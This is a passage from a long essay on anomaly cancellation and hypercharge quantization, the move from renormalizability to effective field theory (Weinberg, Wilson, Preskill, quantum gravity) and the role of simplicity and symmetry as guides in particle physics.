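If *Y*Q is not zero, *y* must be 3*Y*Q or −3*Y*Q. The first choice gives *Y*u = 4*Y*Q and *Y*d = −2*Y*Q, and setting *Y*Q = 1/6 reproduces every entry in the table. The second choice exchanges the charges of the two right-handed quarks. *Dark hyperCharge Symmetry* (2024) counts this as a separate solution, but swapping the two quarks leaves the triangle conditions unchanged, so the second solution only relabels them. The two solutions differ only if one has already decided which right-handed quark pairs with which left-handed one to acquire a mass.

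The remaining case, *Y*Q = 0, is also a solution. The left-handed particles and the right-handed electron then have no hypercharge, and the two right-handed quarks have equal and opposite hypercharges. *Standard Model Anomalies in Curved Space-Time with Torsion* reports that physicists have called this assignment "bizarre", and excludes it using observed facts, including the existence of charged electrons. *Lectures on Field Theory and the Standard Model* (2023) makes the common statement that anomaly cancellation fixes the charges up to an overall scale, but this case is an exception.

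The overall scale of the hypercharges is arbitrary, since doubling every hypercharge and halving the strength of the force changes nothing. Electric charges also depend on the hypercharge of the Higgs field, which does not appear in the triangle diagrams because the Higgs boson is not a fermion. Requiring the Higgs field to give the quarks and the electron their masses fixes its hypercharge. Together with this requirement, the anomaly conditions explain why the proton's charge is exactly opposite to the electron's, which quantum electrodynamics leaves as a coincidence.

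How much of this depends on gravity? Lohitsiri and Tong (2019), in *Hypercharge Quantisation and Fermat's Last Theorem*, drop the gravitational condition and find infinitely many solutions, including ones in which the ratios of the charges are irrational. For example, both right-handed quarks could have hypercharge 1/6 and the right-handed electron about −0.63. They then require all charges to be whole-number multiples of some unit. After a change of variables, the cubic condition turns into

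$$v^3+w^3=1$$

for fractions *v* and *w*. This is Fermat's equation for cubes, which Euler treated in the eighteenth century, and its only solutions in fractions have *v* or *w* equal to zero. Those give the observed charges. The *Y*Q = 0 case, which has to be treated separately, is the only other possibility, and both satisfy the gravitational condition automatically. One can therefore assume either gravity or quantized charges and derive the other requirement. The second route is less of an explanation than the first, because the main evidence that hypercharge is quantized is the pattern of charges that physicists wanted to explain.

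### What a right-handed neutrino changes

The table has no right-handed neutrino. *Field Theory and Standard Model* says that adding one causes no problem, because it has no charge and contributes to no triangle. That is true if its hypercharge is zero, but the conditions no longer force it to be zero. With a hypercharge *Y*ν for the new particle, the same algebra gives

$$Y_e=-3Y_Q-y,\qquad Y_\nu=-3Y_Q+y$$

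and *y* can take any value. Lohitsiri and Tong describe the solutions as mixtures of ordinary hypercharge and B − L, the number of baryons (protons, neutrons and their relatives) minus the number of leptons.

If the neutrino had a tiny charge ε, all the conditions would still hold with charges of −1 + ε for the electron, 1 − ε for the proton and −ε for the neutron. Hydrogen would be neutral, but helium, with two neutrons, would not. Consistency would no longer explain why ordinary matter is neutral, and physicists would have to rely on measurement.

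A Majorana mass for the right-handed neutrino would restore the derivation. This kind of mass requires no left-handed partner, but it is possible only if the right-handed neutrino has zero hypercharge. Neutrinos have mass, but nobody knows whether any of it is Majorana, so whether anomaly cancellation fully explains the observed charges depends partly on an open experimental question.

Nowakowski's *A Note on Charge Quantization Through Anomaly Cancellation* reports earlier findings that charges are not fixed in a Standard Model with more than one generation and massless neutrinos, because charges can differ between generations. For example, one could raise the charges of the electron and its neutrino by ε and lower those of the muon and its neutrino by the same amount, and every anomaly sum would still be zero. However, neutrinos are observed to change from one type into another, which they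 could not do if the types had different electric charges.

### Charm, top and the tau neutrino

Weinberg's 1967 theory of the weak force described only leptons, and the anomalies from its triangle diagrams did not cancel. *An Anomaly Free Version of Weinberg's Model* (1972), by Claude Bouchiat, John Iliopoulos and Philippe Meyer, presents models that include both leptons and quarks so that the anomalies cancel. David Gross and Roman Jackiw concluded in the same year that anomalies spoil renormalizability, the property that made the theory attractive. In *Gauge Theories Without Anomalies* (1972), Georgi and Glashow identified the whole class of gauge theories that avoid anomalies.

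Matching each lepton pair with a quark pair required a fourth quark. Physicists then knew of two lepton pairs, the electron and the muon with their neutrinos, but only three quarks. Theorists had already proposed a fourth in 1970 to explain why certain decays are rare, and experimenters found it, the charm quark, in 1974.

The pattern soon repeated when experimenters discovered the tau in 1975 and the bottom quark in 1977, each of which seemed to be half of a pair. If the left-handed tau belonged to a doublet with its own neutrino, that doublet contributed −1/2 to the second sum. The obvious way to cancel this was a quark doublet, which would have the bottom quark as its lower member and an undiscovered top quark as its upper one.

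The prediction depended on that "if", because if SU(2) acted on neither version of the tau or bottom quark, that particle would cause no anomaly and need no partner. Some theorists built models without a top quark, but experiments counted against them. In the simplest such models, bottom quarks would fairly often decay into a lighter quark and a pair of electrons or muons, and experimenters did not see this at the expected rate. In the 1980s they also measured the directions in which bottom quarks emerge from electron-positron collisions, which depend on how SU(2) acts on the quark. The results matched those expected for the lower member of a doublet. Later, precise measurements of the W and Z bosons indicated roughly how heavy the top quark should be. Two experiments at Fermilab found it in 1995, at about 175 GeV.

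The tau neutrino also had independent support. Missing energy in tau decays suggested that an unseen particle had carried it off. From 1989, experimenters at CERN found that the Z boson decays at the rate expected for three kinds of light neutrino. Another Fermilab experiment detected the tau neutrino directly in 2000.

Anomaly cancellation gave a good reason to expect both particles, but only when combined with these measurements. It did not constrain the top quark's mass, because masses do not appear in the sums.

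### Generations, colours and Witten's condition

The anomalies cancel within each generation, so the triangle conditions hold for any number of generations and do not explain why there are three.

The anomaly conditions do not fix the number of colours either. If the strong force had *N* colours, with gauge group SU(*N*), and the leptons were unchanged, the 3s in the conditions would become *N*s, and the solution would give quarks electric charges of (*N* + 1)/(2*N*) and −(*N* − 1)/(2*N*). For three colours these are 2/3 and −1/3, and for five they are 3/5 and −2/5. *The Polymorphic Chiral Anomaly* (2026) includes this qualification, stating that the quarks' charges must come in multiples of 1/3 when the number of colours is three.

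Physicists have to find the number of colours by experiment. *Anomalies* mentions pion decay as one method, since the decay amplitude is proportional to *N* times the difference between the squares of the two quark charges. This method works only if physicists already know the charges. If the charges varied with *N* as above, the product would equal 1 for every *N* and the decay would give no information about colour.

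*Field Theory and Standard Model* states that a version of the Standard Model with four colours would be inconsistent. This is true if the quark charges stay at 2/3 and −1/3, but with charges of 5/8 and −3/8, all four anomaly sums vanish. A theory with four colours and three generations still fails, for a reason that Edward Witten discovered in 1982 and that does not appear in any Feynman diagram.

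Witten's anomaly arises in SU(2) gauge theory, where some gauge transformations cannot be built up gradually from no transformation at all. Each of these multiplies the contribution of every left-handed doublet by −1. The signs cancel if the number of doublets is even. If it is odd, every configuration of the SU(2) field has a counterpart that contributes the same amount with the opposite sign, so the total is zero. Any prediction is a ratio of two such totals, 0/0, so the theory is ill-defined even though no negative probabilities arise.

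Each generation has one lepton doublet and one quark doublet for each colour. Three colours therefore give four doublets per generation, so the total is even and Witten's condition holds however many generations there are. Four colours would give five doublets per generation, or fifteen in three generations, which is odd and violates the condition. If the number of generations is odd, the number of colours must therefore be odd too, which links two numbers that otherwise seem unrelated but would still allow five colours.

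Anomaly cancellation leaves even more freedom in the choice of group. A theory with any gauge group is free of triangle anomalies if every left-handed fermion has a right-handed counterpart with the same charges. *Anomalies* also gives examples of anomaly-free theories that treat left and right differently, with the groups SU(5) and SO(10). Theorists have proposed both as larger groups containing the Standard Model's. In four dimensions, one can usually choose a group first and then look for fermions that make the sums vanish.

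### Ten dimensions and the number 496

Superstring theory requires ten spacetime dimensions, where anomaly cancellation severely limits the choice of gauge group. At low energies the theory reduces to supergravity, which combines gravity with supersymmetry. Supersymmetry gives every gauge boson a fermion partner, the gaugino, so choosing the group also determines these fermions. The loops that can cause anomalies have six corners instead of three, and gravity alone can cause an anomaly.

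Adams, DeWolfe and Taylor (2010), in *String universality in ten dimensions*, set out the total anomaly for a group with *n* gauge bosons. In outline it is

$$(\text{gauge fields only})\;+\;(n-496)\times(\text{gravity only})\;+\;\frac{Y_4X_8}{768}$$

The number *n* is also the dimension of the group. The first term vanishes only for groups that satisfy a particular algebraic identity, and the second vanishes only if *n* is 496. The third does not vanish, but it is a product of two simpler factors, *Y*₄ and *X*₈ (this *Y* is unrelated to the hypercharges above). Michael Green and John Schwarz found in 1984 that the third term can be cancelled because it factors in this way.

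Their mechanism uses a field, *B*, that supergravity already contains. Supersymmetry requires *B* to shift under gauge transformations. Green and Schwarz added an interaction between *B* and *X*₈. Because *B* shifts, this interaction is not gauge-invariant by itself, and its change exactly cancels the remaining anomaly. In diagrams, the exchange of a *B* particle, with no loop, cancels the remaining anomaly from a loop of fermions.

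Two groups without U(1) factors pass all these tests. They are SO(32), whose dimension is 32 × 31/2 = 496, and E₈ × E₈, whose dimension is 2 × 248 = 496. When the consistency calculation identified these groups, string theorists knew of a string theory with SO(32) but none with E₈ × E₈. *TASI Lectures on Supergravity and String Vacua in Various Dimensions* (2011) recounts how finding one became a challenge, which David Gross, Jeffrey Harvey, Emil Martinec and Ryan Rohm met by constructing the heterotic string.

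Two other candidates, U(1)⁴⁹⁶ and E₈ × U(1)²⁴⁸, have the right dimension, but their status was uncertain for about 25 years. Adams and colleagues showed that both fail. Gauginos do not interact with U(1) gauge fields, so these fields cause no anomaly in the loops. But supersymmetry still makes *B* shift under U(1) transformations, so the interaction that cancels the gravitational anomaly breaks the U(1) symmetries, with no loop anomaly to compensate. The theory therefore cannot keep both the U(1) symmetries and the symmetry that relativity requires.

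This result is much stronger than any available in four dimensions, but it depends on more assumptions. It assumes supersymmetry and ten dimensions, neither of which anyone has observed, and neither SO(32) nor E₈ × E₈ is the Standard Model's gauge group. To describe the observed world, string theorists have to curl up six of the dimensions, which they can do in a vast number of ways.

### An anomalous theory with a cutoff

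Preskill (1991), in *Gauge Anomalies in an Effective Field Theory*, showed that an uncancelled gauge anomaly is not necessarily fatal to a theory that is meant to hold only up to a cutoff.

His argument begins with a gauge theory in which all the anomalies cancel and a Higgs field gives the gauge boson a mass. If the Higgs field also makes some of the fermions very heavy, physicists working at energies too low to produce them see only the light fermions, whose anomalies may not cancel. Yet the low-energy theory cannot violate unitarity, because it describes the low-energy behavior of a consistent theory. *An Introduction to Effective Field Theories* (2020) works through a simple case and concludes that anomalous gauge theories are "just fine" here, provided the gauge boson is massive.

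The bottom quark was in this situation before the top quark was discovered in 1995. A theory with a bottom quark and no top quark has uncancelled anomalies involving the W and Z, but because those particles are massive, the theory worked well enough at the energies then available. For massive bosons like the W, Preskill's rough limit on the cutoff is 4π times the boson's mass divided by its coupling, or about 1.5 TeV. This is close to the unitarity limit for massive W bosons without a Higgs boson, which applies with or without an anomaly. The top quark's mass is far below this energy.

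For a U(1) gauge boson of mass μ and a single left-handed fermion of charge *eQ*, he estimates the highest possible cutoff as

$$\Lambda \lesssim \frac{64\pi^3\,\mu}{|eQ|^3}$$

With a charge as large as the electron's, the cutoff Λ can be about 70,000 times the boson's mass. Above that energy, making a prediction requires infinitely many measured quantities. If the boson has no mass, the cutoff is zero and the theory doesn't work at any energy. Preskill warns against taking his numbers too seriously because they come from an approximation, but *The UV Fate of Anomalous U(1)s and the Swampland* (2019) follows the same approach and also finds a finite cutoff, with different limits for cubic and gravitational anomalies.

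He also considers a four-dimensional version of the Green-Schwarz trick, which restores the symmetry by adding a field that shifts under gauge transformations. He thinks calling this a cancellation is misleading, because a choice of gauge removes the new field and leaves the original anomalous theory with the same cutoff.

The rule constrains the photon most tightly. Preskill used an upper limit on the photon's mass of about 10⁻²⁵ GeV. If the photon had an uncancelled cubic anomaly of ordinary size, his formula would put the cutoff near 10⁻²⁰ GeV, far below the energy of a single photon of visible light. Electrodynamics works at energies far above this cutoff, so such an anomaly is ruled out.

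The gravitational condition is easier to evade. Preskill finds that a large violation of it would be compatible with the photon's tiny mass if new physics appeared below about 10⁵ GeV, a scale beyond the reach of the Large Hadron Collider. This would require a Higgs field with an extremely small charge, which he considers theoretically possible. That possibility weakens the derivation of the hypercharges, which used the gravitational condition. Lohitsiri and Tong's theorem resolves much of this problem by showing that, for one generation without a right-handed neutrino, any set of charges that satisfies the other three conditions but violates the gravitational one must include irrational ratios. Preskill himself judges the anomaly argument for the hypercharges "very well founded".

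Anomalies must therefore cancel in a theory with a massless gauge boson, and in any theory meant to hold at all energies. If the gauge boson is massive, an uncancelled anomaly limits the energy the theory can reach before new particles must appear. Preskill suggests that if experimenters discovered a heavier relative of the Z boson and found that the known fermions' charges under the new force did not cancel, physicists could calculate an upper limit on the masses of the missing fermions and look for them. They would not have to reject the measurement or the theory.

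## Renormalizability, a requirement that physicists later relaxed

In 1972, Gross and Jackiw warned that anomalies spoil renormalizability. Most particle theorists then considered a theory without this property fatally flawed. A theory is renormalizable if physicists can absorb all the infinities in its loop diagrams into a finite number of measured quantities. Physicists no longer demand this of every theory, and Weinberg, who had relied on the requirement as much as anyone, did much to persuade them that they could drop it.

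### Counting dimensions

Particle physicists use units in which the speed of light and Planck's constant both equal one, so every quantity has units of energy to some power. The electron's charge *e* is a pure number in these units, while Fermi's constant *G*F has units of 1/energy², and this difference determines how the infinities behave.

Suppose two electrons scatter off each other at energy *E*. Leaving out numerical factors, and with Λ for the cutoff, the amplitude is

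$$\mathcal{M}\sim e^2+e^4\ln(\Lambda/E)+\dots$$

The part of the loop that depends on the cutoff has the same form as the leading term, so physicists can absorb it by setting *e* to its measured value. Diagrams with more loops contain higher powers of the logarithm but require no new constants. Physicists absorb the remaining infinities into the electron's mass and the scale of the fields.

In Fermi's theory the corresponding amplitude is

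$$\mathcal{M}\sim G_F E^2+G_F^2\left(\Lambda^2E^2+E^4\ln(\Lambda/E)\right)+\dots$$

Each extra factor of *G*F must come with two more powers of energy. The Λ²*E*² term has the same form as the leading term, so *G*F can absorb it. The last term grows as *E*⁴, and to absorb its infinity physicists must add a new interaction with that energy dependence and measure its strength. The next order requires an interaction that grows as *E*⁶, and so on without end.

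Physicists can predict whether a quantum field theory is renormalizable from the terms in its Lagrangian, the formula that defines the theory. Each term is a constant multiplied by a product of fields and sometimes their derivatives (rates of change in space or time). Every term must have dimension four, meaning units of energy⁴. A boson field has dimension 1, a fermion field has dimension 3/2, and each derivative adds 1. If the dimensions of the fields and derivatives in a term add up to more than four, its constant must have units of an inverse power of energy, and the term is non-renormalizable.

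| Interaction | Dimension of the fields | Units of the constant |
|---|---|---|
| Two electron fields and the photon field | 3/2 + 3/2 + 1 = 4 | none |
| Four Higgs fields | 4 | none |
| Two electron fields and the electric or magnetic field | 3/2 + 3/2 + 2 = 5 | 1/energy |
| Two lepton fields and two Higgs fields | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1/energy |
| Four fermion fields (Fermi's theory) | 6 | 1/energy² |

Only a few combinations of fields have dimension four or less, so a renormalizable theory can contain only a few kinds of interaction.

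### A guide to the weak force

This restrictiveness attracted Weinberg as a graduate student in the 1950s. Freeman Dyson had argued in 1949 that the electron's mass and charge could absorb the infinities of quantum electrodynamics at every order. *Unified Yet Non-fundamental* (Rivat 2026), a history of Weinberg's early work, quotes his 1979 Nobel lecture on the appeal of such a requirement: "Limitations of this sort are, after all, what we most want."

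Special relativity and gauge symmetry permit infinitely many interactions between electrons and photons. One of them, the third in the table, would let the electron's magnetic moment take any value. Requiring the theory to be renormalizable as well excludes every interaction above dimension four and leaves essentially quantum electrodynamics, with the electron's charge and mass still to be measured. Weinberg was impressed that one could almost derive the theory this way.

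A physicist could also have left out the extra magnetic term because it is ugly and unnecessary. Weinberg writes in *What is Quantum Field Theory, and What Did We Think It Is?* that such reasons generally make "good strategies but bad rationales". Renormalizability appeared to supply a proper rationale, but Weinberg (2021) acknowledges in *On the Development of Effective Field Theory* that it explained a theory's simplicity only if the theory was fundamental and described nature at all scales. Otherwise, unknown short-distance physics could remove the infinities instead.

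For his doctorate, Weinberg used the requirement to help decide which weak interactions were basic. A pion, for example, might decay directly into a muon and an antineutrino, or it might first turn into a neutron and an antiproton. He catalogued the interactions that passed a limited test of renormalizability, which ignored loops containing more than one weak interaction, for which nobody had a renormalizable theory. Rivat stresses that Weinberg treated the requirement as a heuristic guide at this stage. Within a year or so, experiments had established that the weak interaction took the form of an improved version of Fermi's theory. That interaction has four fermion fields and dimension six, so the best available theory of the weak force failed the full test of renormalizability.

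Weinberg's 1967 model replaced Fermi's interaction with the exchange of W and Z bosons. All of its terms have dimension four or less, but the longitudinal polarizations of massive force carriers can make loop diagrams diverge as badly as they do in Fermi's theory. Weinberg suspected that the model might still be renormalizable because the W and Z get their masses from the Higgs field, but he could not prove it.

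't Hooft's 1971 proof relied on the freedom to choose a gauge. In one gauge, the contribution of a W line falls off quickly enough at high momentum for the dimension counting to work, but unphysical particles appear in the diagrams. In another, only physical particles appear, so unitarity is easy to see, but the infinities look unmanageable. Gauge symmetry guarantees that both choices give the same predictions, so the theory is both unitary and renormalizable. Physicists had largely ignored the model before this proof. In 1973 experimenters found the new kind of weak interaction that the model predicted, which is carried by the Z.

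### Every interaction the symmetries allow

While renormalizability was having this success, Kenneth Wilson was developing a different account of what a cutoff does. Suppose a physicist wants to describe only processes below some energy and leaves everything above it out of the calculation. The omitted processes affect the low-energy results, so the physicist has to account for their effects by adjusting the constants of the remaining interactions and, in general, by adding new interactions.

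In a simple example, two photons scatter off each other through a loop of electrons. At energies far below the electron's mass *m*, the collision cannot produce electrons, and physicists can replace the electron field with an interaction among four photons. This interaction has dimension eight, so the low-energy theory is non-renormalizable even though it comes from a renormalizable one. The interaction's amplitude is of order α²(*E*/*m*)⁴, or about 10⁻²⁶ for visible light, which is far too small to notice in everyday life.

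Wells quotes Weinberg's recollection of hearing Wilson's argument in 1976. Weinberg realized that once a theory has a finite cutoff, "it becomes necessary to introduce every possible interaction, renormalizable or not". If the new physics lies at a high energy *M*, an interaction of dimension 4 + *n* typically has an effect of order (*E*/*M*)ⁿ at energy *E*. At energies far below *M*, only the renormalizable interactions are easy to see. Weinberg attributes the success of the search for a renormalizable Standard Model to the fact that *M* happens to be large. On this account, a non-renormalizable theory is not defective.

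Weinberg had reached a similar view through pions. In the late 1960s he wrote down theories containing the interactions that the pions' approximate symmetry permits, but he and others used only the diagrams without loops, to reproduce known results with less work. In 1979 he showed how to include the loops. The leading amplitude for two pions to scatter grows as the square of the energy, *E*². The next order, *E*⁴, includes diagrams with one loop and new interactions with four derivatives. The infinities from the loop have the same form as these new interactions, so the constants multiplying the interactions can absorb the infinities.

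The theory has infinitely many constants, but only finitely many affect a prediction at a given order in energy. For pions, *M* is about 1,200 MeV. At 300 MeV the *E*⁴ terms are roughly 6 per cent of the leading term, so a physicist who can tolerate an error of that size doesn't need their constants. The old objection, that nobody can make infinitely many measurements, applies only when *E* approaches *M*.

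According to Rivat, Wilson and Weinberg understood effective theories somewhat differently. Wilson saw an effective theory as a coarse approximation to a more fundamental one, while Weinberg saw it as expressing a set of symmetries as completely as possible, whether or not anyone knew the deeper theory. Weinberg's conception leaves open whether there is a deepest theory. Butterfield and Bouatta, in *Renormalization for Philosophers* (2014), see no reason in theory or experiment to rule out an endless series of theories, each accurate in its own range of energies.

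### Gravity as a low-energy quantum theory

Newton's constant is 1/*M*P², where *M*P, the Planck energy, is about 10¹⁹ GeV (or about 10¹⁸ by another definition). General relativity is therefore non-renormalizable for the same reason as Fermi's theory. As Rocci and van Riet recount in *The Quantum Theory Of Gravitation, Effective Field Theories, and Strings* (2024), Weinberg called renormalizability "a good strategy" for theories of the observed interactions in his 1979 Nobel lecture. He admitted that it had not worked for gravity, and suggested that at ordinary energies physicists might be learning only about an effective theory.

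Theorists can make gravity renormalizable by adding terms with four derivatives. The graviton (the particle of gravity) then contributes to a diagram a factor proportional to

$$\frac{1}{p^2}-\frac{1}{p^2-M^2}$$

where *p* is its momentum and *M* is now the mass of an additional particle. At high momentum the two fractions nearly cancel, which tames the loops. But the minus sign gives the additional particle negative probabilities. Crowther and Linnemann (2017), in *Renormalizability, fundamentality and a final theory*, describe support for this approach as favouring good high-energy behaviour over unitarity.

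As an effective theory, gravity needs no such repair. Weinberg considers Einstein's original equations the lowest-order part of a series with more and more derivatives, an approach that John Donoghue and his collaborators have pursued. One of its results is the leading quantum correction to Newton's law. For two masses at rest a distance *r* apart, it multiplies their potential energy by

$$1+\frac{41}{10\pi}\,\frac{\ell_P^2}{r^2}$$

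where ℓP, the Planck length, is about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres. At the width of a proton the correction is less than one part in 10³⁹, so nobody will measure it soon. Still, it is a definite prediction from a non-renormalizable theory, and it requires no new measured constants, because the unknown interactions at this order affect only masses that are in contact.

In *Why Do We Want a Theory of Quantum Gravity?*, Crowther (2025) describes this low-energy theory as an extremely good approximation for all present tests of gravity. It fails near the Planck energy, where infinitely many terms matter, so it cannot describe the deep interior of a black hole or the earliest moments of the universe. If physicists had strictly required renormalizability, they would have had to reject the theory at every energy.

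### Neutrino masses

The strongest evidence from particle physics for relaxing the requirement comes from neutrinos. With only renormalizable interactions and no right-handed neutrinos, the Standard Model conserves lepton number (the number of leptons minus the number of antileptons), apart from minute effects. This conservation is accidental, meaning that nobody imposed it and it results from how few interactions have dimension four or less. It also keeps neutrinos massless.

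At dimension five, the Standard Model's gauge symmetry permits only one kind of interaction, with two lepton fields and two Higgs fields, and it violates lepton number. Its constant is some number divided by Λ. In empty space each Higgs field has a value of about *v*, or 246 GeV, so the interaction becomes a mass term for the neutrino:

$$m_\nu\sim\frac{v^2}{\Lambda}$$

Experiments on neutrinos that change type measure differences between the squares of their masses, and the larger difference implies that at least one neutrino weighs 0.05 eV or more. Taking 0.05 eV, or 5 × 10⁻¹¹ GeV, gives

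$$\Lambda\sim\frac{(246\ \text{GeV})^2}{5\times10^{-11}\ \text{GeV}}\approx10^{15}\ \text{GeV}$$

Weinberg, Howard Georgi and Helen Quinn had earlier calculated that the strengths of the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces become roughly equal at about this energy. The agreement is suggestive, but the estimate of Λ assumes that the unknown coefficient of 1/Λ is close to one. If the coefficient were one millionth, Λ would be only about 10⁹ GeV.

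Weinberg thinks the discovery of neutrino masses gives the effective theory "a strong boost", though he does not claim them as a prediction, since Bruno Pontecorvo had already proposed them to explain a shortage of neutrinos from the sun. The discovery also shows why a strict ban on non-renormalizable terms would have been unwise. However, renormalizable terms can also account for the masses if right-handed neutrinos are added to the theory. If these couple to the Higgs field in the usual way, the coupling has to be tiny, about 3 × 10⁻¹³. If they also have very large Majorana masses, they produce the dimension-five term at low energies, much as the W boson produces Fermi's interaction.

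Interactions of dimension six can violate the conservation of baryon number, which would let protons decay. Weinberg expects physicists to observe such violations eventually. If the relevant interaction had the same Λ as the neutrino term and a constant near one, a crude estimate puts the proton's lifetime at about 10²⁹ years, but experiments have shown that it exceeds 10³⁴ years for the decays that are easiest to detect. Either the scale behind proton decay is higher or something else suppresses the decay, so physicists cannot assume that all the missing interactions share one scale.

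### The Standard Model against its effective version

Wells asks which is the better theory, the Standard Model with only its renormalizable terms or the version with all the others:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{effective}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SM}}+\sum_{n,i}\frac{\eta_i}{\Lambda^n}\,O_i^{(4+n)}$$

Each *O* is a product of fields with dimension 4 + *n* that respects the Standard Model's symmetries, and each η is a number that physicists have to measure. Both versions can fit the collider data equally well, because physicists can choose a smaller value for any η that conflicts with the data.

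Wells first applies the standards of the physicist Burton Richter, who wanted theories to be testable and to simplify matters. The original Standard Model does better on both, because it makes firmer predictions and has far fewer constants. Even at dimension six, the effective version with three generations of particles has 2,499 constants for terms that conserve baryon number, compared with about 18 constants in the original theory. Wells then tries three criteria from the philosopher Paul Thagard. The two versions explain equally many facts, and the original is simpler, but the effective version gains from an analogy with pions, because physicists found that they needed the higher terms to describe them.

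Physicists nevertheless prefer the effective version, and Wells attributes this to consistency. In his view, a theory must include every interaction its symmetries allow unless there is an explicit reason to leave some out.

Wilson's argument doesn't support a claim this strong. The renormalizable Standard Model doesn't contradict itself by omitting nonrenormalizable interactions, and its infinities cancel without them. The contradiction arises only for someone who says that the theory has a finite cutoff with unknown physics above it, and that this physics has no effect below it. Gravity gives physicists good reason to accept a cutoff, and most do. So consistency favours the effective version only if there is a cutoff, which someone who believed the Standard Model to be final would deny.

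### Dirac, Feynman and the Landau pole

Some of the founders of quantum electrodynamics never accepted renormalization as proper mathematics. Harvard's *Dirac in 1982* reproduces part of an interview in which Dirac said that handling infinite quantities was "not mathematically a logical process" and amounted to "working rules". He also wanted an explanation of why 1/α is about 137, and expected no major advance in atomic theory without one.

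In his Nobel lecture, *Richard P. Feynman*, Feynman said he suspected that renormalization merely swept the difficulties "under the rug", though he was not sure. His main worry was unitarity, the requirement that probabilities add up to one. To get finite answers, he had spread the electron's interaction with light over a small distance, and the probabilities then no longer added up to exactly one. The discrepancy shrank as he reduced the distance, but he could not prove that it vanished, and he feared that it would remain at very high orders, perhaps the 137th.

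In 1972 't Hooft and Martinus Veltman published a way to control the infinities that preserves unitarity order by order, which removes Feynman's difficulty from any calculation that physicists will actually perform. Effective theory also weakens Dirac's objection, because with a finite cutoff nobody has to subtract one infinity from another. The physicist relates the charge measured at one energy to the charge measured at another, and both are finite. If electrons are the only charged particles, the leading approximation is

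$$\frac{1}{\alpha(E)}=137-\frac{2}{3\pi}\ln\frac{E}{m}$$

The strength α grows with energy because virtual electron-positron pairs partly screen a charge, and a more energetic probe penetrates further through the screen. With all known particles included, 1/α falls to about 128 at the mass of the Z boson, and experiments confirm this.

But the formula also shows that renormalizability does not guarantee that a theory holds at all energies. When the logarithm reaches about 646, the right-hand side is zero and α is infinite. This is the Landau pole, which Lev Landau and his colleagues found in 1954. It lies at 10²⁸⁶ eV, far above the Planck energy of 10²⁸ eV. In the Standard Model, where hypercharge replaces electric charge, the corresponding pole is near 10⁵⁰ eV, which is still far above the Planck energy.

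The calculation assumes that α is small, so it is unreliable close to the pole, and Crowther allows that the pole may be an artifact of the approximation. But there is other evidence of a problem, because when theorists try to remove the cutoff from quantum electrodynamics completely, the measured charge appears to go to zero, leaving a theory without interactions. *Struggles with the Continuum* reports the conventional view that the theory is inconsistent because of problems at very short distances. These problems don't affect the theory's superb agreement with experiment, because the experiments take place at energies where the cutoff makes no noticeable difference.

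### Must a theory of gravity hold at all energies?

Many physicists still expect a theory of quantum gravity to be "UV-complete", meaning that it gives predictions at arbitrarily high energies (UV, for ultraviolet, is shorthand for high energy). Crowther and Linnemann argue that this expectation is left over from the years when renormalizable theories were succeeding. In their view, the task is to describe what happens at the Planck scale, so a theory only has to be "UV-better" than the present one.

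They point out that completeness in this sense is a formal property, not evidence of truth. Newtonian mechanics gives answers at every distance, but the answers are wrong for atoms. They add that if a unified theory lies beneath both gravity and the Standard Model, or if there is an endless tower of theories, then the theory of gravity may be an approximation and need not hold at all energies. It has to be complete only if it and the Standard Model are separate and both fundamental, the outcome that physicists hoping for unification least want. Proponents of string theory, however, commit themselves to completeness by offering it as a theory of everything.

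Crowther and Linnemann extend the argument to mathematical consistency, meaning freedom from infinities. This is reasonable for infinities at energies above the range where a theory is supposed to apply. The argument would not justify accepting negative probabilities within that range, and Crowther and Linnemann count conflicts with unitarity as a drawback of some approaches.

String theorists often answer with the example of Fermi's theory, whose bad behaviour at high energies led physicists to the W boson. The example supports looking for new physics near a theory's cutoff, but the theory that replaced Fermi's only had to behave better at high energies, and it still has a Landau pole.

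A more serious answer is that completeness can make a theory predictive. Near the Planck energy, a physicist needs some way to determine infinitely many constants. Weinberg proposed in the 1970s that gravity might be "asymptotically safe", meaning that its constants approach fixed, finite values as the energy rises without limit. Most sets of constants would not do this. If the sets that do can be described by only a few free parameters, a few measurements would determine all the constants. Calculations have found evidence for such fixed values, though only after discarding most of the possible interactions. Crowther and Linnemann accept completeness as a guide in this kind of search, but they note that the constants might come close to the fixed values and then move away at still higher energies. The theory could then remain useful at the Planck scale without being complete.

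The best reply requires certain principles, rather than a single theory, to hold at all energies. Wells cites a 2006 result by Allan Adams, Nima Arkani-Hamed and three co-authors, who showed that some effective theories cannot be the low-energy form of any theory that obeys the standard assumptions about causality. In a simple case, massless particles without spin scatter with an amplitude proportional to *cE*⁴/Λ⁴, and *c* must be positive. If experimenters measured a negative *c*, they would have evidence at low energy that unitarity, the limit on the speed of signals or another of the result's assumptions fails somewhere. Requirements on physics at energies that nobody can reach therefore constrain theories at low energy. Crowther and Linnemann could accept this constraint, since it requires the principles to hold at every energy whether one theory or an endless series of them describes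 the physics.

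## Simplicity, symmetry and elegance as guides

Physicists who prefer the effective version of the Standard Model accept thousands of unmeasured constants so that the theory can follow one rule, that every interaction the symmetries allow must appear. The theory is arguably simpler in its principles, even though the extra constants make it less simple. Branahl finds this conflict between two measures of simplicity throughout the search for physics beyond the Standard Model, and it is one of his main reasons for distrusting simplicity as a guide.

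### Fewer things or fewer principles

When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, astronomers could either add an unseen planet or change Newton's law. Adding Neptune complicated the solar system but kept the theory simple. Branahl thinks particle physicists cannot separate new objects from new laws as easily, because a new elementary particle usually comes with new laws, and a new symmetry comes with new particles.

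Occasionally a theory improves on both kinds of simplicity at once. In 1964 Murray Gell-Mann used a symmetry to reduce hundreds of supposedly elementary particles to combinations of three quarks. Most later proposals have traded one kind for the other. A unified theory with the gauge group SO(10) has one group instead of three, but 45 force carriers instead of 12. "Minimal" models add as few particles as possible but accept less appealing principles. No experiment has yet supported either approach, so a physicist who appeals to simplicity has to specify which kind.

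This problem arises even for single equations. In *Beauty & Revolution in Science*, McAllister (1996) gives an example from the philosopher Rom Harré. One can judge a formula's simplicity by its number of variables or by its highest power, and neither standard has a better claim. The formula *y* = *x*³ is simpler than *y* = *x* + *z* by the first standard but less simple by the second.

Ideas of simplicity have also changed. Newton found simplicity in a single law of gravitation, while Leibniz looked for it in general principles such as continuity and conservation. Branahl thinks particle physics has moved from Newton's ideal to Leibniz's. Symmetry has a precise definition, but physicists can still be wrong about which symmetries are fundamental. Astronomers once preferred circular orbits because a circle is more symmetric than an ellipse, but physicists no longer consider the shape of an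 orbit a basic law.

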